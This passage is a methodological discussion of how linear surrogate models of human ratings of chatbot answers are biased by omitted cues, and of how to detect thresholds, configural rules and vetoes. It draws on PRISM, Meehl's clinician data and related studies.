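The reason is easiest to see in probit regression, a close relative of logistic regression. It assumes that the reviewer picks answer A when A's weighted lead plus a random error is above zero. The analyst sees only which answer won, so she can measure weights only relative to the size of the error. By convention, she sets the error's standard deviation at 1. Suppose she omits a cue whose contribution to A's lead has a variance of 1. That contribution becomes part of the error, raising its variance to 2 and its standard deviation to 1.41. The regression still sets the standard deviation at 1, so it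 divides every remaining weight by 1.41.

Matthews and Badi (2014), in *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials*, derived a formula that covers this shrinkage and omitted-variable bias together. With one included cue and one omitted cue, it is

$$w_1^{*} \approx \frac{w_1+\delta w_2}{\sqrt{1+c^2w_2^2v}}$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the true weights on the included and omitted cues, $w_1^{*}$ is the weight the regression finds, and $v$ is the variance of the omitted cue that the included one can't predict. The numerator is the biased weight from before. The denominator shrinks it. For probit regression $c$ is 1, and for logistic regression it is about 0.59, so an omitted contribution with a variance of 1 divides logistic weights by only 1.16. Stronger omitted cues do more damage. In one of Matthews and Badi's simulations, a true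 treatment effect of 0.5 came out at 0.21 because the logistic regression left out two patient characteristics with weights of 2.

In a clinical trial, randomization makes the treatment unrelated to the patients' characteristics, but leaving those characteristics out of the model can still shrink the estimated treatment effect. Similarly, when an analyst asks reviewers for choices, leaving out something they notice shrinks the model's weights even if the set of answers is fully crossed. All the weights shrink by the same factor, so she can still compare them with one another. She can't safely compare them between two groups of reviewers, because the group that responds more to unmeasured things will have smaller weights on everything else.

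When the omitted cue is also correlated with an included one, the two effects on the included cue's weight can have opposite signs. Suppose length has a weight of 0.3, accuracy has a weight of 1, and they correlate at 0.1. Omitting accuracy from a probit regression raises the weight on length to 0.4 and then shrinks it to 0.28, slightly below the true value. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) makes the same point about health surveys, where a taste for risk may raise both drinking and smoking and still leave the fitted coefficient too low.

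Shrunken weights can still predict correctly. In the probit example with the factor of 1.41, suppose A's lead on the measured cues is 0.5. Reviewers choose A in 69% of the pairs where the two answers tie on the omitted cue, but in 64% of all pairs, which is what the shrunken weights predict. Changes in the chance of winning are therefore safer to compare than raw coefficients. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) notes that average changes of this kind are more stable than coefficients when people choose between two options, but warns that omitted cues have more complicated effects with more than two.

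### What the PRISM survey did not ask about

An analyst can miss cues even when she takes the reasonable step of asking people what they want from a chatbot. In the PRISM study, participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety in a survey before chatting. Chen and colleagues designed seven of their twelve text cues as proxies for these qualities. The survey didn't cover the other five, which were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, validation, and refusals and disclaimers.

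| Cues in the regression | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Author model and screen position only | 0.195 |
| With the seven proxies added | 0.226 |
| With the five unasked-about cues added | 0.231 |
| With all twelve added | 0.256 |

The seven proxies alone give about half the improvement of all twelve cues. The two sets' separate gains, 0.031 and 0.036, add up to only slightly more than their joint gain of 0.061, so the sets mostly predict different parts of the ratings.

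The proxies may also have missed the qualities they were named for. After each conversation, participants scored the answer they had rated highest on the same seven qualities. Chen and colleagues regressed these scores on all twelve text cues, controlling for the type of conversation and the length of the prompt:

| Perceived quality | Its proxy | Coefficient of the proxy | Strongest cue |
|---|---|---|---|
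| Factual and informative | Informational density | 0.00 | Length (0.16) |
| Covers several viewpoints | Viewpoint markers | 0.12 | Length (0.15) |
| Helpful and relevant | Relevance | 0.07 | Refusals and disclaimers (−0.12) |
| Creative | Lexical diversity | 0.03 | Refusals and disclaimers (−0.11) |
| Reflects my values | Personal similarity | 0.07 | Refusals and disclaimers (−0.08) |
| Well written and coherent | Coherence | 0.11 | Coherence (0.11) |
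| Safe | Caution markers | −0.01 | Coherence (0.05) |

For five of the seven qualities, the strongest cue was one the survey had not asked about. Informational density was unrelated to how informative people found an answer, so its slightly negative weight in the regression on ratings is hardly evidence that people dislike informative answers.

A regression that includes a cue called "accuracy" may still not control for accuracy, because a bad proxy leaves most of the omitted-variable bias in place. In the example with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, adding a proxy that correlates 0.3 with accuracy lowers the weight on length only from 0.50 to 0.48. With a proxy correlated at 0.7, the weight on length is still 0.37, nearly twice its true value of 0.2.

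The participants' scores are imperfect evidence about the proxies. People rated only the answer they had liked best, and only after the whole conversation, so they may have called it factual because they liked it. Nobody checked the facts, so the study doesn't show whether longer answers were more accurate or only seemed so.

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) used a cue closer to content. They analysed 12,249 choices from SciArena, where 102 researchers compared AI answers to scientific questions. For each answer, they used a language model to estimate how much of its content was missing from the other. One standard deviation more unique content raised an answer's chance of winning by 4.2 percentage points. Extra length had no significant effect (−1.2 points), and more citations lowered the chance by 3.5 points.

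One would expect this result if people reward length mainly because longer answers contain more. When unique content is held fixed, the extra words in a longer answer are mostly repetition. But the voters were scientists reading answers with citations, and they may never have favoured length at all. Rerunning the regression without the content cue, to see whether length gains weight, would help show which explanation is right.

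### Two answers from the same model

When both answers come from a single model, as in the later turns of a PRISM conversation, a cue can't gain weight merely because better models tend to have more of it. Chen and colleagues estimated the weights again in these pairs, and at least six of them were closer to zero than in the first turn:

| Cue | First turn, different models | Later turns, same model |
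|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | 1.84 |
| Relevance | 3.69 | 1.12 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 | −0.81 |
| Coherence | 1.58 | 0.83 |
| Personal similarity | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Viewpoint markers | 0.65 | 0.01 |

Bias from differences between models may not explain the two-thirds drop in the weight on length after the first turn, because the first-turn regression already had a separate constant for each model, which removes any average difference in quality between them. Other explanations are at least as plausible. Two answers from one model usually differ less in length, and a weight per standard deviation falls when the standard deviation does. The prompts also changed. In the first turn, the weight on length was higher for long prompts and controversial topics, so brief follow-up questions could lower it even if the regression omitted no cue.

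In the later turns, the weights on length, relevance, coherence and refusals keep the same sign when one model wrote both answers, so these cues don't merely indicate which model wrote an answer. But 1.84 may not be the true weight on length, because the longer answer may also be more thorough, and the regression doesn't measure thoroughness.

The first-turn weights could still be right despite their 54.8% accuracy in these pairs. If reviewers choose almost at random between similar drafts, even their true weights would do little better.

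Comparing answers to one prompt has the same limit as comparing answers from one model, because it leaves every difference between the answers themselves.

### Looking for what is missing

An analyst can look for an omitted cue by reading the answers on which the surrogate was most wrong. She subtracts the predicted ratings from the actual ones and reads, say, the twenty answers with the largest positive differences and the twenty with the largest negative ones. If many of the answers the surrogate overrated lecture the user, she can measure lecturing and test that measure on judgments she has not yet used. Some large differences will come from the reviewer's mistakes. If she showed the reviewer some answers twice, she should start with those where the surrogate's prediction was far from both ratings.

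Checking the errors for a missing cue works worst when the bias is greatest. Least squares makes the errors uncorrelated with every included cue, so the weight on length already includes whatever part of accuracy length can predict. In the earlier example, when length and accuracy have a correlation of 0.5, accuracy accounts for 36% of the variance in the errors, and a careful reader might well notice that it is missing from the model. When the correlation is 0.95, the weight on length is 0.77 instead of the true 0.2, but accuracy accounts for only 7% of the variance in the errors.

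If she can't find the missing cue, she can calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn her finding. *The sensitivity of linear regression coefficients' confidence limits* (2009) gives a bound for linear regression:

$$|b-\beta| \le SE(b)\times |t_W|\times |\rho|$$

Here $b$ is the fitted weight, $\beta$ is what that weight would be if the model included the missing cue, and $SE(b)$ is the ordinary standard error of $b$. $t_W$ measures how strongly the missing cue is related to length. In a regression that predicts length from the missing cue and the other cues, it is the missing cue's coefficient divided by that coefficient's standard error. $\rho$ is the correlation between the missing cue and the ratings, after removing from both what the measured cues explain.

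Suppose a researcher has 290 judgments, five cues and a weight on length of 0.30, with a standard error of 0.05. To bring the weight to zero, $t_W$ times $\rho$ must reach 6. If $\rho$ is 0.5, $t_W$ must be 12, so the missing cue must correlate about 0.58 with length after she allows for the other cues. She can check whether any cue she measured is that strong, but the comparison depends on the quality of those cues. Someone who used the weaker PRISM proxies as a benchmark would conclude that hardly any missing cue could matter.

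Researchers also add cues to a regression to see whether a weight changes. For example, Kirk and colleagues found that adding length lowered the coefficient for sycophancy from 2.73 to 2.25 on one measure of preference. Economists often use such changes to calculate Oster's delta, which compares how strongly the omitted variables are related to the variable of interest with how strongly the measured ones are. Researchers report the delta that would reduce the estimated effect to zero, and usually consider a value above 1 reassuring.

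Masten and Poirier (2022), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, prove that a delta of 1 or less is always enough to reverse an effect's sign, even if reducing the effect to exactly zero would take a much larger delta, unless the researcher also limits how large the bias can be. In their reanalysis of a study of social capital and the rise of the Nazi party, an effect of exactly zero required a delta of −32, but a negative effect required only 0.586. This is possible because delta is a ratio, and several quite different effects can fit the same value. The simpler bound above is easier for an analyst of chatbot ratings to interpret, because a weight has to pass through zero before it changes sign.

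### Choosing new texts by their cues

All these checks reuse judgments the analyst already has. She can also use her surrogate to pick new answers for reviewers to judge, then see whether their judgments match its predictions.

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) examines whether people can tell that a machine wrote a personal profile. In the main experiments, 4,000 people judged profiles for a dating site, a freelance marketplace and a home-rental site, some of them written by GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI models. Participants were right only 50% to 52% of the time, but they made similar mistakes. They tended to think a human had written profiles that mentioned family or used "I" a lot, although neither cue distinguished human profiles from machine-written ones. A regression on 15 cues correctly predicted 57.6% of the judgments of profiles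 not used to fit it, compared with about 54% for always predicting that the participant would answer "human".

Jakesch and colleagues then generated many new profiles and kept those that their fitted models scored in the top fifth for seeming human. New participants judged 65.7% of these to be human-written, compared with 51.6% of ordinary machine-written profiles and 51.7% of profiles written by people. So using a surrogate to select texts could still shift people's judgments considerably, even though it agreed only weakly with individual judgments.

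The experiment is a good test of the surrogate's predictions but a weaker test of its weights. The researchers selected whole profiles instead of editing one cue at a time, so selecting a profile that mentions a family may also select one that is more specific or tells a better story. The new profiles also came from the same language models as the old ones, so any omitted cues probably kept their usual correlations with the measured ones. When those correlations hold, a surrogate with biased weights can still predict well. Also, only the dating experiment relied on the regression alone, while the other two used a trained language model, by itself or with the regression.

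### Editing one property

A stricter test is to change one property of an answer and ask reviewers to compare the two versions. The properties that the edit doesn't change, including those nobody thought to measure, are the same in both versions, so they can't bias the comparison.

In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) used such edits to study receptiveness, which means showing that one understands another person's view while still disagreeing with it. They had language models rewrite replies that told Reddit users they had behaved badly, making the replies more receptive without changing the verdict. In a preregistered experiment, 200 people each compared five original replies with their rewrites. The rewrites changed the average length by less than seven words. On a seven-point quality scale, rewriting raised the scores of human-written replies by 1.50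 points and those of model-written replies by 0.13.

These two results are hard to explain with a single weight on receptiveness. The edits raised receptiveness by 2.7 standard deviations in the human replies and by 2.2 in the model replies, so a constant weight would predict a gain of about 1.2 points for the model replies. Isley and colleagues point out that the model replies were more receptive to begin with, and that people's preference for a rewrite was weaker when the original was already receptive. But they acknowledge that the rewrites may have differed in other ways, such as fluency. A language model probably tidies the prose when it rewrites a blunt Reddit comment, and has less to tidy when it rewrites its own reply. Some of the 1.50-point gain for the human replies may therefore come from better writing.

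Other rewriting studies have the same difficulty. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had improved. They preferred the new versions for clarity, which the model's instructions often mentioned, and slightly preferred them for authenticity, which the instructions had not asked for.

When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to be more receptive, the models' verdicts shifted towards the user. The verdicts hardly moved when each model wrote its answer first and then revised the wording. Analysts who want to change only the style should therefore edit finished answers rather than ask for new ones.

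She can borrow wording for her instructions from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which prompts a model to change one attribute, preserve all the others and then check its own work. That prompt produces training data for reward models. A model's check on itself is weak protection when people's judgments depend on the result, so she should measure her other cues before and after each edit. If the property she is testing is warmth, for example, she can also request a second version of every answer that is rephrased but no warmer. If reviewers like that version as much as the warm one, they are responding to the rewriting itself, not the warmth. This comparison won't help with a property that can't change alone, such as factual accuracy, because correcting an answer's facts changes its content.

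An edit can then confirm or contradict a fitted weight. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Hosking and colleagues, who found that people were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. The effect appeared both when the researchers measured assertiveness and when they manipulated it, so an omitted cue is an unlikely explanation. If the two results had disagreed, an edit that changed only assertiveness would have been the better guide to what people respond to, but the measured association could still have predicted their judgments of ordinary answers.

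## What happens when reviewers do not simply add up the cues

A weighted sum gives every cue one fixed effect. If the weight on accuracy is 12, a standard deviation of extra accuracy adds 12 points whether the answer is clear or muddled. Real reviewers may reward that extra accuracy quite differently in the two cases.

### Thresholds, configural rules and vetoes

Some reviewers react to a cue only when it crosses a threshold. A reviewer with a threshold of 300 words doesn't care whether an answer has 100 words or 250, but he takes off 20 points if it has 350. His rule isn't linear in length, but it is still additive if he takes off the same 20 points whatever the answer's accuracy and tone.

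In configural judgment, the effect of one cue depends on another, so a model that scores each cue separately and adds the scores cannot reproduce the ratings exactly. *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists* (Ganzach, 1997) focuses on two forms. Under a conjunctive rule, the judgment depends mainly on the cues with low values, so a warm tone does little to raise the rating of an inaccurate answer. Under a disjunctive rule, the cues with high values matter most, so one outstanding quality can earn a high rating for an otherwise poor answer.

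A veto is the most extreme form of a conjunctive rule. A reviewer who won't tolerate fabricated citations rejects an answer as soon as he finds one, however clear or complete the answer is.

### Why a weighted sum still fits

Suppose a reviewer accepts only answers that are both accurate and clear, and he sees equal numbers of all four combinations. Write $A = 1$ for an accurate answer, $C = 1$ for a clear one, and $y = 1$ for an answer he accepts. Least squares gives

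$$\hat{y} = -0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5C$$

| Answer | Reviewer's decision | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and clear | 1 | 0.75 |
| Accurate but unclear | 0 | 0.25 |
| Clear but inaccurate | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |

Every prediction is off by 0.25, so the average squared error is 0.0625. The variance of his decisions is 0.1875, so $R^2$ is 1 − 0.0625/0.1875, or 0.67. Yet if the analyst accepts every answer with a prediction above 0.5, her decisions match his exactly. The weights are still wrong, because they add half a point for clarity whether or not the answer is accurate, when clarity is worth a full point in an accurate answer and nothing in an inaccurate one.

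The same thing happens with graded ratings. Suppose he rates each answer by the worse of its two qualities, both measured in standard deviations. The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them:

$$\min(A, C) = \frac{A+C}{2} - \frac{|A-C|}{2}$$

The first term is a weighted sum. If accuracy and clarity follow a bell curve, the second term is uncorrelated with both of them, so the regression gives each cue a weight of 0.5 and treats the gap as error. How much that costs depends on how often the gap is large:

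| Correlation between accuracy and clarity | Variance explained by the weighted sum |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 48% |
| 0 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 0.8 | 96% |

Another reviewer rates each answer by the better of its two qualities. His formula has a plus sign before the gap, but the regression produces the same two captured weights of 0.5 and the same $R^2$ for both reviewers. Yet he gives a very accurate but unreadable answer a high score, while the other reviewer gives it a low one.

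Inconsistent ratings make the difference even harder to detect. If the first reviewer has a reliability of 0.78 and the cues correlate at 0.5, the weighted sum explains about 70% of the variance in his ratings, and even a perfect model would explain only 78%. An analyst who never showed him the same answer twice could easily attribute all of the roughly 30% left unexplained to his inconsistency.

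Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, credits Dawes and Corrigan with the general explanation. A weighted sum will capture most of a non-linear rule as long as increasing one cue never lowers an answer's rating, whatever its other cues. Both reviewers above meet this condition, because they favor accuracy and clarity in every answer, or favor one and are indifferent to the other.

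### A refusal that is sometimes right

The condition fails when a cue helps some answers and hurts others. Suppose a reviewer wants a chatbot to refuse harmful requests and comply with benign ones. He gives 1 to the right response and 0 to the wrong one. A refusal therefore gains a point on a harmful request and loses a point on a benign one. If a share $h$ of the requests are harmful, and the chatbots refuse both kinds equally often, the weight on refusal is

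$$h \times 1 + (1-h) \times (-1) = 2h - 1$$

When half the requests are harmful, the weight on refusals is zero, and the analyst may conclude that refusals don't matter to the reviewer, even though he judges by nothing else. If only 10% are harmful, the weight is −0.8, and he appears to dislike refusals strongly. The 31-point penalty for refusals that Movva and colleagues found in the Arena votes is likewise an average over whatever visitors happened to ask.

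For the weight on refusal to depend on whether the request is harmful, the analyst has to include the product of the two cues or give refusals of harmful and benign requests separate weights. Adding harmfulness only as a separate cue would shift the predicted ratings of all answers to harmful requests by the same amount, whether they refuse or comply, and the weight on refusal would still be the same for harmful and benign requests. If the regression compares answers to the same prompt, the separate harmfulness cue drops out because it is the same for every answer.

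### A veto that almost never applies

A rule can also go unnoticed because it rarely applies. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs contain fabricated citations, and the reviewer rejects those 20 and accepts the rest. A surrogate that misses 15 of the 20 and gets everything else right agrees with him 98.5% of the time, but one that accepted everything would agree with him 98% of the time. The useful figure is the share of his rejections that the surrogate catches, which is 25%.

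Small samples make this problem worse. If 2% of outputs have the fault, an analyst who collects 50 judgments has a 36% chance of seeing no examples. With 200 judgments, she can expect to see about four.

Even with an accurate cue for fabricated citations, a weighted sum can misrank answers, because it subtracts a fixed penalty where the reviewer rejects the answer outright. Suppose a reviewer gives zero to any answer with an invented source, and his ratings of answers without invented sources average 60. The regression estimates a penalty of about 60 points. An excellent answer that would otherwise get 95 then has a predicted rating of about 35 if it contains an invented source, while a weak answer without one has a predicted rating of 30. The surrogate therefore ranks the answer with the invented source higher, which the reviewer would never do.

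### Psychologist D

Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s expected experts to judge configurally, interpreting each cue in light of the others, and were surprised by how well weighted sums predicted the experts' judgments. In the best-known case, a psychologist whom Hoffman called Psychologist D described an elaborate method for rating sociability, but a plain weighted sum predicted his ratings better (.91) than a formula based on his own description (.88).

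H. T. Martin interviewed five counselling psychologists at length for a 1957 doctoral dissertation. One of them, D, said that for a high rating he expected two or three of the scores for exhibitionism, dominance and heterosexuality to be at least one standard deviation above average, and the score for abasement to be middling or low. He read the other four scores in pairs. Deference and succorance (a wish for others' support) raised the rating if both were extremely low and lowered it if both were extremely high. Change and affiliation counted only if both were quite high or both quite low.

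Hoffman turned this into six terms: the four single scores and the product of each pair. He then rescaled every term to play down middling values. These six terms replaced the eight original scores, so the comparison shows only that this particular set of configural terms predicted D's ratings slightly worse than the plain scores did. A fairer test would have added the products to a formula that already contained the plain scores.

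A product also only loosely matches what D said. If the scores are measured from their averages, very low scores on both deference and succorance give a large positive product, and so do very high scores on both, but D said these two cases pushed his rating in opposite directions. If the scores are measured from zero, the product rises whenever either score rises, much as a sum does. D may have described his method badly, or Hoffman's formula may be a poor translation of the description.

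Some evidence went against D's account of himself. When asked how much each of the six terms mattered to him, he rated both pairs as more important than they were in the regression. But Hoffman had only one man's ratings and no margins of error for the weights, and he conceded that his generalizations were "perhaps reckless at this point".

### A task built to be configural

D's real method is unknown. In an experiment that Goldberg describes, Yntema and Torgerson (1961) removed part of this uncertainty by setting the correct answers themselves. Participants learned to judge objects that varied in size, shape and colour. Two of these cues had six values and the third had five, giving 180 combinations, and the correct value of each combination followed a complicated configural pattern. Participants saw the combinations repeatedly, with feedback. By the end, one participant's judgments correlated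 .84 with the correct answers. The predictions of a linear model fitted to his judgments correlated .89 with those judgments.

Both figures measure accuracy against the right answers, not how well the model predicted the participant. The formula was more accurate than he was, presumably because it left out his random errors, which is why Goldberg cites the result. The result also bears on configural judgment. One weighted sum correlated .89 with the right answers, so the best weighted sum must account for at least 79% of the variation in a pattern that two experimenters had designed to be configural. The participant might have learned the true pattern imperfectly or learned an additive approximation to it, and the .89 is compatible with either.

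### How to test for a configural rule

One response to these results was to test whether configural formulas fitted better. In 1970 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed formulas for non-compensatory judgment, in which strength on one cue can't make up for weakness on another. His conjunctive formula multiplies the cues instead of adding them, so a value near zero on any cue lowers the whole product. A companion formula for disjunctive judgment rises steeply when any cue approaches its maximum.

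Comparing formulas by how well they correlate with the ratings can mislead in this direction too. Suppose accuracy and clarity each take the values 1, 3 and 9, and a reviewer adds 10 points every time either one triples:

| | Clarity 1 | Clarity 3 | Clarity 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy 1** | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| **Accuracy 3** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Accuracy 9** | 20 | 30 | 40 |

The reviewer is adding the cues, since better clarity adds the same number of points to his rating at every level of accuracy. But accuracy multiplied by clarity ranks the nine answers exactly as he does, ties included, so its rank correlation with his ratings is 1. The sum of accuracy and clarity does worse because it ranks an answer with 9 and 1 above an answer with 3 and 3, which he rates equally. An analyst who chose the formula with the higher rank correlation would wrongly call him conjunctive. Birnbaum (1973)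 warned against this mistake, using invented data that were perfectly additive and that a multiplicative formula fitted very closely.

In "Weak Inference with Linear Models" (1977), Norman Anderson and James Shanteau argued that a high correlation is poor evidence for an additive model, because the model would correlate nearly as well with the ratings if it were false. In five sets of experimental ratings from that period, plots and statistical tests showed clear departures from additivity, yet an additive model correlated between .964 and .9997 with the ratings.

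Anderson's school tested additivity directly. To do this for chatbot answers, an analyst would write four versions of each answer (accurate and clear, accurate but unclear, inaccurate but clear, and inaccurate and unclear) and have the reviewer rate them all. The analyst would then compare how much accuracy raises the ratings of the clear and unclear versions. If the reviewer is adding the cues, the two increases are equal apart from noise, and a plot of the four average ratings shows two parallel lines. For a reviewer who accepts only answers that are both accurate and clear, with acceptance scored as 1 and rejection as 0, accuracy adds 1 to clear answers and 0 to unclear ones. The test clearly shows that this reviewer is not adding the cues, even though the linear model predicts every decision correctly.

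The rating scale can make a reviewer who adds up the cues look as if he doesn't. Suppose he gives 60 points to an answer that is neither accurate nor clear, and thinks accuracy and clarity are each worth 30 more. He would give an answer with both 120, but the scale stops at 100, so accuracy adds 30 points to an unclear answer and only 10 to a clear one. It is much safer evidence if the plotted lines cross, meaning that a cue raises ratings in some cases and lowers them in others. Stretching or squeezing the scale can't turn a preference for refusals into a preference against them.

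Slovic, a psychologist at the Oregon Research Institute, reviewed a study that applied such tests to radiologists judging from X-ray signs whether gastric ulcers were malignant. He reported that in many instances the radiologists used the signs configurally, meaning that their interpretation of one sign depended on the others, but that a linear combination of the signs could still predict most of the variability in their diagnoses.

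Other researchers studied the process rather than the ratings, by having experts think aloud or by recording which information they looked at and in what order. According to Ganzach's 1997 review of earlier work, such studies often found that experts' thinking was non-linear, while few studies had detected configural judgment in the ratings themselves. Both findings can hold, because a reviewer might check an answer's sources first, stop if one is fake and otherwise go on to the prose, and still produce ratings that a sum of the cues predicts well. Watching where he stops reading could reveal this rule after a handful of answers. It would reveal less about a reviewer who always reads to the end, since he could combine what he has read in many ways.

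### Ganzach's reanalyses of Meehl's data

The longest argument over configural judgment concerned a single set of ratings. In the mid-1950s Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, had 29 clinicians (13 staff psychologists and 16 trainees) judge 861 psychiatric patients from their scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Each clinician saw 11 scores per patient and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Meehl chose this task because clinicians believed that the pattern of the scores mattered more than any single score.

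Goldberg found a hint of non-linear judgment in these data. He fitted one linear model to each clinician's judgments and another to the patients' actual diagnoses, then correlated what the two models left unexplained. The average correlation was only .08, but a clinician's random slips shouldn't correlate with anything. *Determinants of linear judgment*, a paper on the lens model, points out that such a correlation can come from a missing variable as well as from non-linear use of cues. Meehl's clinicians had seen only the 11 scores, all of them in the model, so non-linear use is the more likely explanation.

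Attempts to identify the non-linear rules failed for years, until Yoav Ganzach tried a simpler idea. In *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995), he added a measure of how much a patient's scores differ from one another, called scatter, and it improved the fit to the clinicians' judgments. The version in his 1997 paper is

$$Y = a + \sum_{i} b_i X_i + c\,\sqrt{\sum_{i} (Z_i - \bar{Z})^2} + e$$

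Here $Y$ is the judgment, the $X$'s are the 11 scores, the $Z$'s are the same scores in standard deviations and $\bar{Z}$ is the patient's average. Two patients can have the same average even if one has two moderate scores and the other has one very high and one very low. A clinician who adds up the scores rates them about equally. A disjunctive clinician, swayed by the worst symptom, rates the second as more disturbed, so $c$ is positive. For a conjunctive clinician, $c$ is negative. With only two cues, scatter is proportional to $|A-C|$, the gap between a reviewer who goes by the worse quality and one who goes by the better.

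The scatter coefficient was statistically significant for 25 of the 29 clinicians, including all 13 staff psychologists, and averaged .162 for the staff and .105 for the trainees. Ganzach suggested that clinical training teaches people to look for pathology, so experienced clinicians give the most alarming score even more weight. But adding scatter raised the average $R^2$ by only .01, from about .58. The effect was detectable because each clinician had judged 861 patients. An effect of that size would reach significance about one time in five with 50 judgments per person, and about three times in four with 290.

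A clinician who simply adds scores could also favour uneven profiles if each extra point counts for more than the last. For example, if he squares two scores before adding them, scores of 5 and 5 give 50, while scores of 8 and 2, with the same average, give 68. Ganzach preferred the configural explanation because it lets researchers use the same measurement scales in different studies. That preference is reasonable, but it doesn't test which explanation is correct, and Meehl's natural profiles didn't cross high and low scores in the way Anderson's method requires.

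The clinicians' habit also had some merit. In the 1998 paper, Ganzach calculated scatter separately for the scores linked to psychosis and those linked to neurosis, and used both to predict the hospitals' diagnoses. He fitted the formula to one set of patients and tested it on another. Adding the two scatters to Goldberg's best linear formula raised its correlation with the diagnoses from .44 to .46, and from .41 to .45 when he swapped the two sets. Ganzach's explanation is that one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis, so the highest score deserved extra weight. Clinicians who gave more weight to the psychotic scatter also tended to do better on the part of the diagnosis that a linear formula missed.

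A later paper with the same main title, *Nonlinear Models of Clinical Judgment*, estimates the non-linearity shared by a group of judges. This is useful when each reviewer has judged only a few outputs, because individual errors cancel out and the shared rule remains. It would miss a veto that only one reviewer applies.

### Ratings of chatbot answers

In the PRISM study, Chen and colleagues compared their weighted sum with gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree can test whether an answer has more than 60 words and, only if it does, whether it has a list, so boosting can learn thresholds and configural rules that nobody specified in advance.

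The boosted model's pairwise accuracy was 1.11 percentage points higher than the linear model's 65.8%. But the boosted model was also trained on the order of each pair instead of the ratings, and that change alone improved a linear model by 0.35 points. The remaining 0.76 points (95% interval 0.43 to 1.10), or about one more correct pair in every 130, are the better estimate of what flexibility adds.

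This small gain corresponds to roughly two percentage points of explained variance under the bell-curve formula for pairwise accuracy, at least as much as scatter added for Meehl's clinicians. We can't tell from the gain which rule the boosted model learned. It could be a threshold for length, a penalty for refusals in otherwise helpful answers, or something about particular chatbots, since the inputs included which model wrote each answer.

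Chen and colleagues found clearer signs of configural judgment when they let the weights depend on the conversation. The comparison point is a conversation on a topic of the participant's choice with a prompt of average length:

| Cue | Change in weight on controversial topics | Change per standard deviation of prompt length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +1.68 | +1.38 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | +1.18 | −0.06 |
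| Relevance | −1.43 | −0.25 |
| Lists and headings | −0.54 | +0.25 |

Changes of more than one point in either direction are too large to be plausibly due to chance, and the others are compatible with zero. People who had written a long prompt gave more credit for a long answer. Reviewers also penalized refusals less on controversial topics, so that change is positive even though refusals normally have a negative weight. This resembles a milder version of the imaginary reviewer who wants some requests refused. The usual weight of 5.56 for length is an average over all these conversations, and it would change if people brought different questions.

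These analyses were exploratory, and participants chose how much to write. People who write long prompts may simply want long answers, or may ask questions that need them. The boosted model's inputs described the answers, not the prompts, so its 0.76-point gain probably doesn't include these effects. An analyst who cares about prediction should try adding information about the prompt before trying a more flexible model.

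Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, compared a linear regression, an additive spline model and a neural network. The cues were scores that language models gave 2,000 chatbot answers on ten qualities, such as truthfulness and conciseness. The spline model draws a separate curve for each cue and adds the curves, so it can represent thresholds but not configural rules, in which the effect of one cue depends on another. The neural network can represent both. On answers held out from training, the linear regression had an $R^2$ of .544, the spline model .575 and the neural network .578.

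The spline model's .031 gain over the linear regression may come partly or entirely from having separate weights for scores such as truthfulness and conciseness, rather than from its curves. As Sprejer and colleagues describe it, the regression used the average of the ten scores or the best single score, so it had one weight where the spline model had ten curves. Comparing the spline model with the network is a cleaner test of whether configural rules help, but the network's gain of .003 is too small to mean much with about 400 test answers. When the researchers used less noisy labels, the spline model was marginally ahead of the network, at .695 to .690.

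A language model simulated all of these ratings while playing one of 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. A model following a character description may well judge more or less additively than a person would. Some cues may also already account for how features of the prompt and answer combine. For example, a language model that scores how well an answer follows instructions has read the prompt, so it can give a needless refusal a low score and a proper one a high score. The regression then only has to add that score. Including such a cue is often the easiest way to model a reviewer who likes some refusals and not others.

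### Choosing a test for each kind of rule

The analyst can look for a threshold by plotting the surrogate's errors against one cue. For the reviewer who objects to answers longer than 300 words, the actual ratings would be higher than predicted just below 300 words and lower than predicted just above. An additive spline model can check all the cues for thresholds at once, if the analyst compares its predictions of held-out judgments with those of a linear model that uses the same cues.

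Configural rules are harder to detect in natural outputs. The usual method is to add the product of two cues to the regression, but when cues are correlated, their product is nearly the same as the square of either one. If accuracy and clarity follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.9, their product correlates at 0.95 with accuracy squared. The regression then can't distinguish a reviewer who wants both qualities together from one who values each additional bit of accuracy more than the last. Writing four versions of each answer avoids this problem because it makes the cues uncorrelated.

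A researcher who suspects a veto can test for it by adding the fault herself. She replaces a real citation with an invented one in some excellent answers and some mediocre ones, then has the reviewer rate the original and altered versions at different times. If the excellent answers fall from 90 to 10 and the mediocre ones from 50 to 10, he is applying a veto. If both fall by 40 points, he is subtracting a penalty, and a weighted sum describes his scoring correctly.

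| Kind of rule | What a linear surrogate shows | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or curve in one cue | A steady weight over the whole range | Errors plotted against the cue, or an additive spline model |
| Conjunctive or disjunctive use of two cues | Ordinary weights and high agreement | Four crossed versions of each answer, or a scatter term when judgments are plentiful |
| Cue whose effect reverses with the request | A weight near zero, or one that shifts with the mix of requests | Separate weights for each kind of request |
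| Veto on a rare fault | Very high overall agreement | The fault added to good and mediocre answers, and the share of rejections caught |
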